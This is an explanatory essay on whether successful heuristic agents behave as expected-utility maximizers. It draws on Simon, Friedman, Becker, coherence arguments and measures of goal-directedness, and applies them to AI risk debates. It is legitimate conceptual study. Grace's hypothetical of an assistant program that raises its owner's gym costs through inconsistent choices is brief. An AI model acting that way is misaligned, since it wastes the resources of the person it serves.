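# As-if optimization: whether a successful heuristic agent behaves as a maximizer

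## The question and the terms it needs

As-if optimization is the idea that an agent can behave exactly as though it were maximizing some quantity without calculating the maximum. Economists have relied on it since the 1950s to defend theories in which consumers and firms always find the best option. Researchers on advanced AI took it up later because much of their theory describes ideal maximizers, which no real person or machine is. The hard case is an agent that succeeds by following simple rules. Does its success show that it behaves like a maximizer?

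In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon describes a person selling a house. Offers arrive one at a time, and she must accept or refuse each before she sees the next. She has settled on $15,000 as an acceptable price and sells to the first buyer who offers more. The paper argues against the "economic man" of the textbooks, who knows his options, ranks every outcome and works out which option is best. Simon saw no evidence that people do such computations when they face a choice of any complexity.

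The seller's rule is a heuristic, a simple rule for judging or choosing that ignores part of the available information. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, add that such processes may be conscious or unconscious. The seller ignores how many buyers might still turn up and how far an offer exceeds her figure. A heuristic agent is one whose behaviour comes from rules like this, not from computing and comparing utilities. Her heuristic is satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets an aspiration level (here $15,000) instead of searching for the best. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, write that an agent who keeps meeting options below the level may lower it and go on looking.

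To ask whether she maximizes, one needs something for her to maximize. A preference ranks one outcome above another. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that a higher number means a more preferred outcome. Where the outcome is uncertain, the expected utility of an option is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probabilities of its outcomes. Suppose the seller has an offer of $16,000 today, and if she refuses it she must sell tomorrow to whoever comes. Tomorrow's offer will be $9,000, $16,000 or $20,000, each with probability one third. Let her utilities for those prices be 0, 8 and 10. Then

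expected utility of refusing = (1/3 × 0) + (1/3 × 8) + (1/3 × 10) = 6,

while accepting gives her 8 for certain. An expected utility maximizer with these numbers accepts.

### What the house seller might be maximizing

The obvious candidate for what the seller maximizes is money. In an appendix, Simon derived the acceptance prices that would maximize the expected sale price. Each day's best acceptance price equals what the seller can expect to get if she refuses that day and sets the best prices from the next day on. If there is a last day on which she will take any offer, she can calculate the prices by working backward from it.

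With the offers above, the last day brings $15,000 on average. The best acceptance price on the day before is therefore $15,000, and a seller who takes the first offer above that figure does what a maximizer of the expected price would do. She averages $17,000 over the two days. If there is one more day at the start, with the same three possible offers, refusing on that day is worth $17,000. The maximizer therefore turns down $16,000 on the first day, accepts only $20,000, and averages $18,000 over the three days. The seller with the fixed rule still accepts $16,000 on the first day and averages about $17,667, so she no longer maximizes the expected price.

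She may still be maximizing something else. If each further day of waiting is as bad for her as losing $1,000, refusing on the first day is worth only about $15,667, so selling at $16,000 is the right choice. If prices count only as satisfactory (1) or unsatisfactory (0), as Simon supposed, accepting a satisfactory offer yields 1, the highest possible value, and refusing an unsatisfactory one leaves her a chance of getting 1 later. She therefore maximizes expected utility by that measure too.

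Simon expected the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even though both are very satisfactory. He replied that she may never have both offers at once, so she is really choosing between a known offer and an unknown later one. He also argued that the two-valued scale may be a fair approximation to a finer one if extra money soon stops mattering much to her. Both replies are reasonable, but the two-valued function is suspiciously convenient because it does little more than restate her rule in numbers. With enough freedom in choosing the utility function, one can be found to fit any behaviour, and much of the dispute is about how much freedom to allow.

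### Computing a maximum, matching one, and predicting choices

"The seller maximizes" can mean three things. The first is that she computes a maximum by listing her options, assigning utilities and probabilities to their outcomes, and picking the option with the highest expected utility. The second is that she is an as-if maximizer, meaning that her choices match those of a maximizer, however she makes them. The third is that an observer who treats her as a maximizer will predict her choices correctly, including choices in situations the observer has not yet seen.

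Computing demands more of the seller than matching does. She can apply an acceptance price she already has just by checking whether the current offer exceeds it, but to compute the best price she needs, as Simon noted, virtually complete information about the probabilities of offers in every later period. He thought a real seller would instead start with a high price, watch what offers come in, and adjust the price until one meets it, "without ever making probability calculations". Such a seller might end up at the maximizing price, near it, or well away from it, depending on the market and on how she adjusts. Simon claimed only that people find this kind of adjustment good enough.

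A utility function can also match an agent's past choices and still mispredict later ones, as the worked example shows. In the two-day market, the seller chooses as someone maximizing the expected price would. An observer who inferred that she is maximizing it would wrongly predict that she refuses $16,000 on the first day of the three-day market. She accepts it, as an observer who assumed that she cares only about getting a satisfactory price would have predicted. Both utility functions fit all her choices in the two-day market, so an observer can't tell from those choices alone which one to use in the next market.

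For a heuristic agent, the claim about computing is false by definition, so the dispute concerns matching and predicting. In his 1953 essay, the classic defence of as-if reasoning, the economist Milton Friedman argued that a theory's assumptions need not be realistic if its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose. Artinger and colleagues contrast this with Simon's interest in the decision process itself, and in situations where the standard theory's assumptions do not hold. Friedman and Simon could have agreed on every choice the house seller made and still disagreed about what a theory of her should contain.

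### The argument under test

The argument that a successful heuristic agent must nonetheless behave as a maximizer runs in four steps:

1. The agent succeeds reliably in a rich environment.
2. So others do not systematically exploit it or outcompete it.
3. So its choices fit some utility function; it is an as-if maximizer.
4. So the problems posed for ideal maximizers apply to it as well.

The closest published work is Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the project of making AI systems act in accordance with human values). It describes a traveller who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and who will pay $50 for a taxi to the city she prefers each time. After three rides she is back where she began and has spent $150. The entry argues that strong and general optimization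 removes such waste wherever there is an obvious alternative that is easy to adopt, so the resulting agents will look coherent to human observers. This optimization can come from natural selection, the training of an AI system, or the agent reconsidering its own choices.

That conclusion is more modest than step 3. Perfect coherence takes too much computation for any real agent, and Arbital's considered claim is only that people will be unable to predict any large inconsistency in a highly optimized agent. The entry also allows for exceptions. Some inconsistencies may do too little damage to justify even a small amount of computing to remove them, and some optimization process may produce a very capable agent yet overlook a particular kind of inconsistency. Simple rules could plausibly survive for the first reason, because the effort a rule saves may outweigh the occasional loss it causes.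 *Agency*, a page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes a still weaker claim, that an agent with preferences probably faces pressure towards greater coherence, and so towards being more goal-directed. Such pressure could still leave an agent far from step 3.

Arguments from competition are meant to show that successful agents maximize. Markets bankrupt wasteful firms and natural selection removes wasteful animals, so the survivors must behave more or less optimally. Coherence arguments are meant to get from step 2 to step 3. They try to show that if an agent's choices break certain consistency rules, someone can lead it into a needless loss, as the taxi drivers do with the traveller. Mathematical results called representation theorems then supply the utility function, by proving that any agent whose preferences obey a suitable set of such rules acts as if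 it maximized expected utility. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reviews this chain and rejects it, arguing that an agent can leave some pairs of options unranked and still avoid exploitation, provided it takes some account of what it has already turned down. Friedman's argument aims to establish step 3 directly, in its predictive form, without appealing to exploitation.

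Simon's later work on the fit between a rule and its environment is evidence against inferring from an agent's success that it maximizes in general. A rule may succeed because it suits one setting, as the $15,000 price suits the two-day market, but fail to match any maximizer of the same quantity elsewhere. One can also check step 3 rule by rule, asking, for example, whether satisficing always yields consistent choices, or look at how consistent the choices of successful people, animals and language models are. Step 4 needs separate support even if the earlier steps hold, because some problems for ideal maximizers may arise from what the agent chooses and others from calculations that a heuristic agent never does.

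The question has practical stakes for people who study advanced AI, because many older arguments about the danger of such systems describe an agent that maximizes expected utility. Some writers hold that the worry no longer applies if real agents, including humans, rely on heuristics. *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, a pseudonymous post (DragonGod, 2023), argues that no human or animal maximizes a single fixed utility function and that most safety work on such agents will therefore prove useless for powerful real systems. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, criticizes pessimists in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) for assuming that an AI model pursues one narrow goal, though he grants that models' long-term coherence rises with their capability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of the pessimistic case, replies that the number of goals is irrelevant, since an agent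 that wants a hundred things can maximize a weighted sum of them (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, 2026). His reply leaves open whether the agent maximizes at all. Steven Byrnes addresses that question in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where he argues that impressive feats do not happen by chance, so an AI that accomplishes them must either search for actions that bring about what it wants or imitate humans.

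### What counts as success, and as a rich environment

Step 1 contains two phrases that are easy to accept but hard to define. One is "reliably succeeds", which needs a standard of success. The taxi traveller loses by her own standard, since she wanted to keep her money. In competition the standard is external, such as profit or number of offspring, and Artinger and colleagues likewise judge a decision strategy by profit or by the accuracy of its predictions. An agent can succeed by one standard and fail by another. The house seller who takes $16,000 on the first of three days does worse than she could on price, but if she hates waiting, she does as well as possible by her own standard.

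The standard must also specify how well an agent has to do to count as successful. If success means doing as well as possible by some fixed measure, then the successful agent is a maximizer by definition and the argument proves nothing. If it means getting by, or beating whatever rivals are around, a successful agent can still waste a lot, because its rivals may be wasteful too. The argument is interesting only if the required level is somewhere between these, and its defenders seldom specify that level.

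"Rich environment" is no clearer. DragonGod uses the phrase for the settings in which animals and humans operate, without defining it. Artinger and colleagues use more precise terms. Under *risk*, the agent knows every option, every possible outcome and all the probabilities, as in the worked example above. Under *ambiguity*, the agent knows all the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. An *intractable* problem is well defined but too large for any mind or machine to find the best option; their example is chess, which has roughly 10^120 possible games. Under *uncertainty*, as they use the term, nobody can list in advance everything that might happen. Their example is planning a picnic, which the statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of expected utility theory, thought was already too complex for the theory. Their survey of more than sixty years of research finds that satisficing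 typically does worse than optimizing under risk, but can outperform much more complex strategies under uncertainty or intractability.

An environment might also be rich in the sense that it contains many different tasks or many clever opponents. Sharp traders support the inference from success to consistency, because they give an inconsistent agent many chances to lose money. Uncertainty of the picnic kind weakens the inference, because there is no known best policy for the agent's choices to match and no complete list of outcomes over which to define its utilities. A real house seller can face both at once, with buyers who haggle and a town whose main employer might close next year.

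## Why some utility function fits any behaviour

Taken literally, step 3 of the argument is true of every agent, including agents that fail at everything. Some utility function can be made to fit any behaviour, just as the two-valued scale fits the house seller's.

### The construction

A history is a complete record of what happens, including everything the agent does. Given a list of what the agent would do in every situation it could meet, we can assign utility 1 to each history in which it always acts as listed and 0 to every other history. The agent's behaviour is certain to produce a history with utility 1, the maximum, so the agent maximizes expected utility. If it acts partly at random, the list includes every action it might take in each situation, and the same reasoning applies.

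Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued against inferring from coherence arguments that advanced AI will pursue goals, using the example of a robot that only twitches. Grace (2021) restates his point in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. The robot maximizes a utility function that values making exactly the right twitch at each moment, regardless of the consequences. Its behaviour also fits a utility function that values all outcomes equally, so that every option ties for best. Neither function helps anyone predict the robot, because an observer must already know how it will twitch tomorrow to specify the first, and the second is consistent with any twitch.

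The same method removes apparent inconsistencies. Suppose someone takes an apple over a pear, a pear over an orange, and an orange over an apple. No numbers for the three fruits fit, because the apple would need a higher number than the pear, the pear than the orange, and the orange than the apple. A finer description of the outcomes solves the problem:

| Offer | What she takes (utility 1) | What she refuses (utility 0) |
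|---|---|---|
| Apple or pear | An apple after refusing a pear | A pear after refusing an apple |
| Pear or orange | A pear after refusing an orange | An orange after refusing a pear |
| Orange or apple | An orange after refusing an apple | An apple after refusing an orange |

There are now six outcomes, and none of them appears in more than one choice, so the utilities assigned to them never conflict. This treatment describes the taxi traveller as someone who wanted a tour of the Bay Area, and sometimes such a description is true. Grace gives the example of a tourist who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline could claim to have pumped money out of her, but she wanted the trip.

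### Three strengths of the as-if claim

The content of the as-if claim depends on which observations would count against it. In its weakest form, the claim is only that the agent has a *trivial representation*, a utility function built from its behaviour after the fact, so no observation could refute it.

A *fixed-outcome representation* is a utility function over outcomes that the observer described before seeing the choices. If the outcomes are just the three fruits, no such function fits the cycle unless the chooser doesn't care which fruit she gets. In that case, a function that gives all three fruits the same number would fit. The observer can check whether she cares by asking her to pay a little for each swap, as the taxi traveller did, assuming she would rather keep her money.

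A *predictive representation* is a fixed-outcome representation that is estimated from some of the agent's choices and must then predict the agent's choices in new situations. Wrong predictions refute it, as the house seller's first-day sale in the three-day market refuted the idea that she maximizes the expected price.

The agent's success matters to the argument only in the two stronger versions. Every agent has a trivial representation, whether it is successful or hopeless, so steps 1 and 2 add nothing to the trivial version. Nor can that version support step 4, since a problem peculiar to maximizers can't follow from a property that every agent has. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts that every object in the universe maximizes a function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour, and so gives up the trivial version.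 It defends the predictive version instead, arguing that when modelling something as a maximizer is a good idea, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to whoever does the modelling.

### Consistent by what standard?

Deciding how finely to describe outcomes takes some view of what the agent is trying to do. The economist Amartya Sen imagined a dinner guest who takes nothing rather than the last apple in the basket, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. She breaks a standard consistency rule, which says that adding a second apple should not make her switch from nothing to the first apple, but she is only being polite. Someone who likes cake but never takes the largest slice also breaks the rule, because he takes the small slice when the alternative is a medium one, and the medium slice when there is also a large one.

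Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, called the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused". He argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

The guest is consistent if "the last apple" and "an apple" count as different outcomes. But the fruit table redescribes outcomes in the same way, so we need a reason to allow it in her case. Politeness provides one because it has implications for her other choices. A polite guest should take the last apple if she is alone, or if her host mentions another bowl in the kitchen. If she still declines, politeness was the wrong explanation. "An orange after refusing an apple" has no such implications unless someone explains why the refusal matters.

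Grace makes a related point against Shah. She imagines an assistant program that agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Its owner now pays $6 a week and gets less than the original $5 membership offered. An observer could explain this by supposing that the program likes agreeing to things. Suppose instead that its internal workings favour good memberships and low prices, but weigh them differently in each comparison. Then it wastes money by its own standards, even though some utility function fits its behaviour, and it or its makers have a reason to correct it.

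Grace concludes that pressure towards coherence can make some behaviour more likely even though it rules none out. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the trivial construction settles the matter. She grants, though, that coherence arguments may not apply to a creature that has nothing like preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways, and some heuristic agents are probably like this.

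### Telling goals from mistakes

Both Sen and Grace appeal to the agent's actual goals. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone does not reveal these goals. They divide an agent into a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and must infer both parts from it.

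For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. So the house seller who sells early may want money but misjudge the market, or she may judge the market perfectly but hate waiting. She may even want the lowest possible price and be very bad at getting it. Watching her for longer doesn't show which explanation is right, because the result holds even for an observer who already knows what she would do in every situation.

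Uncertainty about an agent's reward function matters to anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Whatever a helper does, there is some reward function that fits the agent's behaviour and under which the result falls short of the best by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, and one might hope that absurd divisions into planner and reward would turn out to be complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Running the planner on the reward function gives back the behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Three absurd pairs come close to that minimum:

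- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does (in effect, the trivial representation again);
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the agent does.

A sensible pair probably needs a longer program. For instance, people will pay more or less for something after seeing an irrelevant number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include the size of such effects. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd pairs are among the simplest, given a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They argue, but do not prove, that sensible pairs are more complex, because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible".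 Even if that argument fails, simplicity gives no reason to prefer a sensible pair to its mirror image, which reverses both the reward function and the planner. The mirror image is about equally simple, but it describes a person who wants everything she seems to avoid.

Armstrong and Mindermann's solution is to add *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, such as "house sellers like money". Observation alone can't supply these. People must already share many of them, because they often agree about what someone wants and where she is going wrong. Machine learning researchers commonly assume that people choose better options more often and err at random, but Armstrong and Mindermann consider this too strong because human errors are systematic.

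Experiments can also identify an agent's goal in principle, according to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). The observer must see everything relevant, design new environments, and assume that the agent maximizes utility optimally and generalizes perfectly. This is little help in deciding whether a heuristic agent behaves as a maximizer, because the method assumes that it does.

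### Measuring what a utility function adds

Several researchers have tried to put a number on how much a utility function helps to predict behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare it with a plain input-output description. A "device" description maps what a system observes directly to what it does. An "agent" description names a goal and assumes that the system pursues it with occasional errors. If the two start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

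P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

where A is the probability that the agent descriptions, averaged together, give to the observed actions, and D is the same for the device descriptions.

They tested this by steering a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, each move depended on the previous move and the contents of the cell ahead. In the agent descriptions, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent descriptions as under the device descriptions. The agent descriptions also fit better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, which it could have reached in 36. When it ran in circles, its path was more than 200 million times as probable under the device descriptions.

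The device descriptions also won when the triangle simply turned at each wall it met. This is a nearly pure case of a heuristic agent, and a utility description did not help to predict it. The result is limited evidence, though, because avoiding walls was not among the four goals that the agent descriptions could use. The range of permitted descriptions also mattered when the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device descriptions beat any agent description with a single fixed goal, but the agent descriptions won once Orseau and colleagues let the goal change along the way, with a small penalty in probability.

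Whether a system deserves a utility description does not depend on whether it plans, so a heuristic agent can deserve one. The go-playing program AlphaGo includes a network that can pick strong moves without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues point out that a mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the mechanical description "heat when the room is too cold" and the goal description "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

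In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) compare an agent's behaviour with pure chance. In their example, a piece of cheese is equally likely to be to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse moves towards it 80% of the time. For each possible success rate, they use the most random behaviour with that rate to predict the mouse's moves, so an agent can count as goal-directed without being perfect. The best of these predictions gives the moves an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure does not distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it.

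MacDermott and colleagues exclude the trivial representation by defining utility over things other than the agent's own actions, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. Otherwise every agent that doesn't act at random could get the maximum score. For the same reason, they say, scoring a language model against the text it produces would not be very informative.

In another test, an agent had to reach a goal area in a windy grid while avoiding a cliff. As the researchers enlarged the area, the best policy's score for reaching it fell, because more policies could now succeed and success was weaker evidence of aiming at the goal. A satisficer with a low aspiration level would presumably score low for the same reason, even if it always met that level. But when the program instead searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal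 squares, so its behaviour fit a utility function that assigned value only to those squares.

The measure also covers only the kinds of situations the researchers observed the agent in. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference takes them to different parts of the grid. A high score is therefore better evidence for a fixed-outcome representation than for a predictive one, which has to work in new situations.

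Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measure a policy's goal-directedness without relying on any single utility function. Their measure is how much more likely the policy is to result from drawing a reward function at random and finding a nearly optimal policy for it than from drawing a policy at random. In small artificial environments, policies that scored as more goal-directed tended to stay in place less and keep more states within reach.

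Tom Everitt and colleagues try to separate an agent's willingness from its ability, as Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) describe in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. Everitt's team first tests what the agent can do in controlled tasks, then computes the best it could achieve with those abilities and compares that with what it does. This makes telling goals from mistakes less of a guess, but presumably only if the agent does its best in the ability tests.

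Rajcic and Søgaard deny that goal-directedness is an objective quantity. A mouse in a maze may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. These goals may predict the same moves in one maze and different moves in another, and the researcher has to choose which of them to test. They think a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right, but it does not make the scores arbitrary. If a researcher fixes the candidate goals and the rival description in advance, the agent's behaviour determines which fits better. Anyone who asserts step 3 in more than its trivial form should therefore be willing to name both before looking at the agent's choices.

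## Friedman's as-if argument and the replies to it

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953, reprinted 1966), Friedman wrote that economic theory must be more than "a structure of tautologies" if it is to predict anything. His as-if claims therefore describe behaviour that could have turned out otherwise and do not depend on trivial representations. He also gave a reason to expect these claims to hold for successful agents.

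### Billiards, leaves and firms

Friedman's best-known example is an expert billiard player. He suggests predicting her shots by assuming that she knows the formulas for the best directions of travel, judges every angle accurately by eye, calculates very quickly and sends the balls where the formulas require. She doesn't actually do this, and if asked she may say that she "just figures it out". He argues that the predictions should still be excellent, because a player who couldn't reach essentially the same result would not be an expert.

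Friedman treats the leaves of a tree in the same way. They grow as if each leaf sought as much sunlight as its neighbours left available, knew the relevant physics and could move at once to any free position. This hypothesis correctly predicts that leaves are generally denser on the south side of a tree, but less so on the northern slope of a hill. More leaves grow and survive where there is more sun, which produces the same pattern without any leaf seeking light.

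Friedman cared most about firms, which he claimed behave, under a wide range of circumstances, as if they knew all their costs and the demand for their products, and expanded each activity until marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) equalled marginal revenue (what one more unit brings in), which is where profit peaks. One more chair that brings in $8 adds $2 to profit if it costs $6 to make, but loses $1 if it costs $9. A manager may say that he simply prices at average cost. Friedman found this about as informative as the billiard player's answer, since a firm whose behaviour did not come close to maximizing its returns would be unlikely to stay in business for long.

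The examples of the player and the firm share a form:

1. The agent is an expert, or has survived.
2. It would not be an expert, or have survived, if its results fell far short of the best possible.
3. So its results are close to the best possible, and an observer can predict its behaviour by working out what would be best.

The second premise is too strong. An expert has to be much better than most people, but may still be some way from the best possible. Suppose a player makes 95% of her shots. Someone who assumes that she never misses will predict nearly every shot correctly, but he will also predict that she always makes fifteen in a row, which she will do less than half the time (0.95^15 ≈ 0.46). Whether her play is close enough to perfect for the assumption to be useful depends on what he wants to predict.

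### Knowing the goal and the optimum

In billiards, the rules fix the goal and mechanics determines which strokes achieve it. An observer can work out a good shot before the player shoots, so the hypothesis could be refuted. With leaves, the observer can measure sunlight and calculate where there is most of it.

Firms are a harder case because, even if Friedman was right to assume that their goal is expected profit, someone has to find out which course of action is most profitable. Simon (1963), in *Testability and Approximation*, objected that nobody had observed whether firms were at their profit-maximizing positions. He could not imagine a test, because the tester could not find the maximum any more than the firm could. His objection is too sweeping for simple problems like the two-day house sale, where anyone who knows the probabilities can calculate the best acceptance price, but it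 is much more plausible for a manufacturer deciding whether to open a second factory.

An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal doesn't know what the optimal behavior would be either. If a stranger plays an unfamiliar game on a billiard table, many combinations of goal and skill will fit the same shots, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies. The observer could assume that the stranger is an expert and look for a goal that makes every shot a good one, but then couldn't use the stranger's expertise as evidence, having assumed it.

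Even when the goal is known, success at one task supports only a narrow conclusion. Friedman's argument gives some reason to treat the billiard player as a maximizer of points scored. But she may play close to the optimum and still choose badly between practice, sleep and paid work. Step 3 of the argument under test concerns her choices in general, and her skill at billiards is little evidence about those.

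### Judging a theory by its predictions

Friedman's essay is better known for another thesis, which people often confuse with the argument from success. Friedman held that the only relevant test of a theory is whether it correctly predicts the phenomena it is meant to explain, however unrealistic its assumptions. He also argued that important theories will have wildly inaccurate assumptions, because they explain a lot while leaving out most of the detail.

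This thesis is about how to assess theories, and it doesn't require anyone to be successful. If a maximizing model predicted the purchases of confused shoppers, Friedman would accept it. The argument from success, by contrast, gives a reason, before any test, to expect a maximizing model to work, and that reason is a claim about what experts can do. Berg and Gigerenzer cite the economist Chris Starmer's point that Friedman and his co-author Savage relied on a tacit model of mental processes to justify ignoring mental processes.

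Friedman illustrates his argument with the law that a falling body covers a distance of ½gt² in t seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The law strictly holds only in a vacuum, yet it works for a ball dropped from a roof. Simon replied in 1963 that this is because air resistance hardly affects the ball, so conditions are close enough to a vacuum. He proposed a "principle of continuity of approximation", by which a theory's conclusions will be approximately correct if real conditions are close enough to its ideal assumptions. The principle explains falling balls well, but it doesn't cover the leaves, which don't calculate even approximately and only have to grow into roughly the arrangement that calculation would produce.

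In *Why Look Under the Hood?*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (1992) argues against the thesis while granting, for the sake of argument, that economists care only about predicting a limited range of phenomena. People who buy a used car likewise care only about how it will drive, but a test drive covers a tiny sample of its future performance. A mechanic who looks at the engine can tell them something about the rest, especially if they plan to use the car in new conditions. Similarly, finding out how people actually decide provides evidence about predictions that nobody has yet been able to check.

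### When conditions change

Hausman's point matters because an agent can get near-optimal results in familiar conditions and still not respond to new ones as a maximizer would. If a new building shaded the south side of Friedman's tree, leaves that could move at once to the sunniest free position would do so. Real leaves stay where they are, and the tree changes only as it grows. Similarly, a billiard player who calculates shots and one who relies on habit could play indistinguishably on a familiar table. If the table were given a slower cloth, the first would need to change only one number in the calculations, while the second might need a week of practice.

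Friedman's own most famous prediction depended on examining the behaviour behind a statistical relationship, as Picchio argues in *When the “Realism of Assumptions” Mattered*. On the usual account, which some historians dispute, economists in the 1960s trusted the Phillips curve, a statistical relationship in which unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. Governments thought they could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. In 1968, Friedman considered what workers believed. He reasoned that when prices start to rise unexpectedly, workers mistake a higher money wage for a higher real wage and supply more labour. Once they notice that their pay buys less than they expected, they demand more, and unemployment returns to its former level. He therefore predicted that the trade-off would not last, and in the recession of 1973–75 inflation and unemployment rose together.

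Picchio points out that, by the standard in Friedman's 1953 essay, a defender of the Phillips curve could have told him that the curve's predictions were good and workers' beliefs were irrelevant. Hoover (2004), in *Milton Friedman's Stance*, thinks this standard was never really Friedman's. He notes that Friedman and Anna Schwartz imagined statistics showing that the production of dressmakers' pins peaks and bottoms out well before the whole economy does. They said they still wouldn't believe a pin theory of the business cycle, because pins are a tiny part of the economy and nobody can explain how they would drive it. Friedman also preferred to explain the position of leaves by growth rather than by sunlight-seeking, because the growth explanation covers more phenomena.

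Whichever reading is right, the episode shows that knowing what produces an agent's choices is often the best way to tell when a fitted utility function will stop predicting them. Friedman himself complained that the dispute over whether assumptions must be realistic had led economists to neglect the conditions under which their theories hold.

### Simon's Nobel lecture

Friedman thought that asking managers how they set prices was a poor test of the theory of the firm, like asking people in their eighties why they had lived so long. Simon agreed that theories should be tested by observation but saw no need to observe only markets. "But we do have microscopes," he said in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978). Researchers can watch people making decisions, second by second if necessary. Theories of maximizing and theories like Simon's make different,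 specific predictions about what they will see, so a wrong prediction about one manager can refute a theory just as a wrong prediction about a market can.

An economist who only wants to forecast prices may reply that individual managers are not her concern. Step 3 is about the individual agent, so this reply does not help defend it.

Friedman had also claimed that economists had applied the maximizing hypothesis countless times without contradiction, though he admitted that this evidence was very hard to document. Simon therefore went through four of the most important facts that economists cited in its favour:

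- **Demand:** People generally buy less of something when its price rises. Many kinds of behaviour short of maximizing have this effect.
- **Production:** When economists fit a standard formula to data on output, labour and capital, the weight on labour equals labour's share of the product, as the theory of maximizing firms predicts. The same match can appear if the data come from mere bookkeeping, in which the value of output equals labour cost plus capital cost.
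- **Costs:** The theory requires a firm's average costs to fall and then rise as it grows. In many industries they level off or keep falling.
- **Executive pay:** Top salaries rise with the logarithm of company size. A custom that fixes the ratio between a manager's salary and those of his immediate subordinates is enough to explain this, while deriving it from profit maximization takes special assumptions about managerial talent.

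Simon concluded that nobody had found a fact in aggregate data that only maximization could explain. He acknowledged that proving this would take a much longer review.

### Shoppers who choose at random

In his argument about consumer demand, Simon could cite an economist from the opposing side, Gary Becker, a leading champion of rational choice theory. Becker had shown in 1962 that demand falls when prices rise even if consumers choose at random. In his model, as Moscati and Tubaro (2011) describe it in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, each consumer is equally likely to pick any point on her budget line, which contains all the ways of spending her whole income on two goods.

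Suppose that each consumer has $120 to divide between coffee at $2 a cup and other goods at $1 each. She can buy anything from 0 to 60 cups, so the average is 30. If coffee goes up to $3, the most she can buy is 40 cups and the average falls to 20. Peck (2006) gives the general formula:

average demand = average share of income spent on the good × income ÷ price.

Here the average share is one half, which gives ½ × 120 ÷ 2 = 30 cups before the rise and ½ × 120 ÷ 3 = 20 after it. A consumer who maximized the product of the number of cups and the number of other goods would buy the same amounts.

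Higher prices also make people poorer, so economists often check what happens when income rises to compensate. At $3 a cup, the old average purchase of 30 cups and 60 other goods costs $150. If every consumer has $150, they buy 25 cups on average, which is still fewer than 30.

Individual shoppers are far less orderly. If each makes a new choice after the price rises and her income stays at $120, one in three buys more coffee than before. Under a basic consistency rule, someone who picks one bundle when she could have had another should not later pick the other when she could have had the first. One shopper in five breaks this rule when her choices under the original and compensated budgets are compared, although the average purchases obey it. Peck (2018) recommends spreadsheet simulations to show students this contrast between individuals and the market.

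An observer who saw only the averages could estimate a utility function from them and correctly predict that shoppers will buy 15 cups each, on average, at $4. The function would predict the average shopper's purchases without describing any actual shopper. Correct predictions about markets are evidence that individuals maximize only if individuals who don't maximize would produce different market behavior. Moscati and Tubaro survey six experiments that use Becker's random consumers as an alternative to rational choice. They judge the as-if defence "weak" for reasons that start from Becker's model.

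Becker added that households may be irrational "and yet markets quite rational". Sundstrom (2014) cautions that this is true if it means that demand curves slope downward, but it doesn't show that the outcome is efficient. In Becker's model, for example, someone who dislikes coffee can end up buying 50 cups of it. Langlois (2009) recounts in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* that the economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had not eliminated rationality, because his consumers take prices as given. Becker's model leaves open whether random behaviour could also produce sensible prices and allocate goods well.

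### Traders who bid at random

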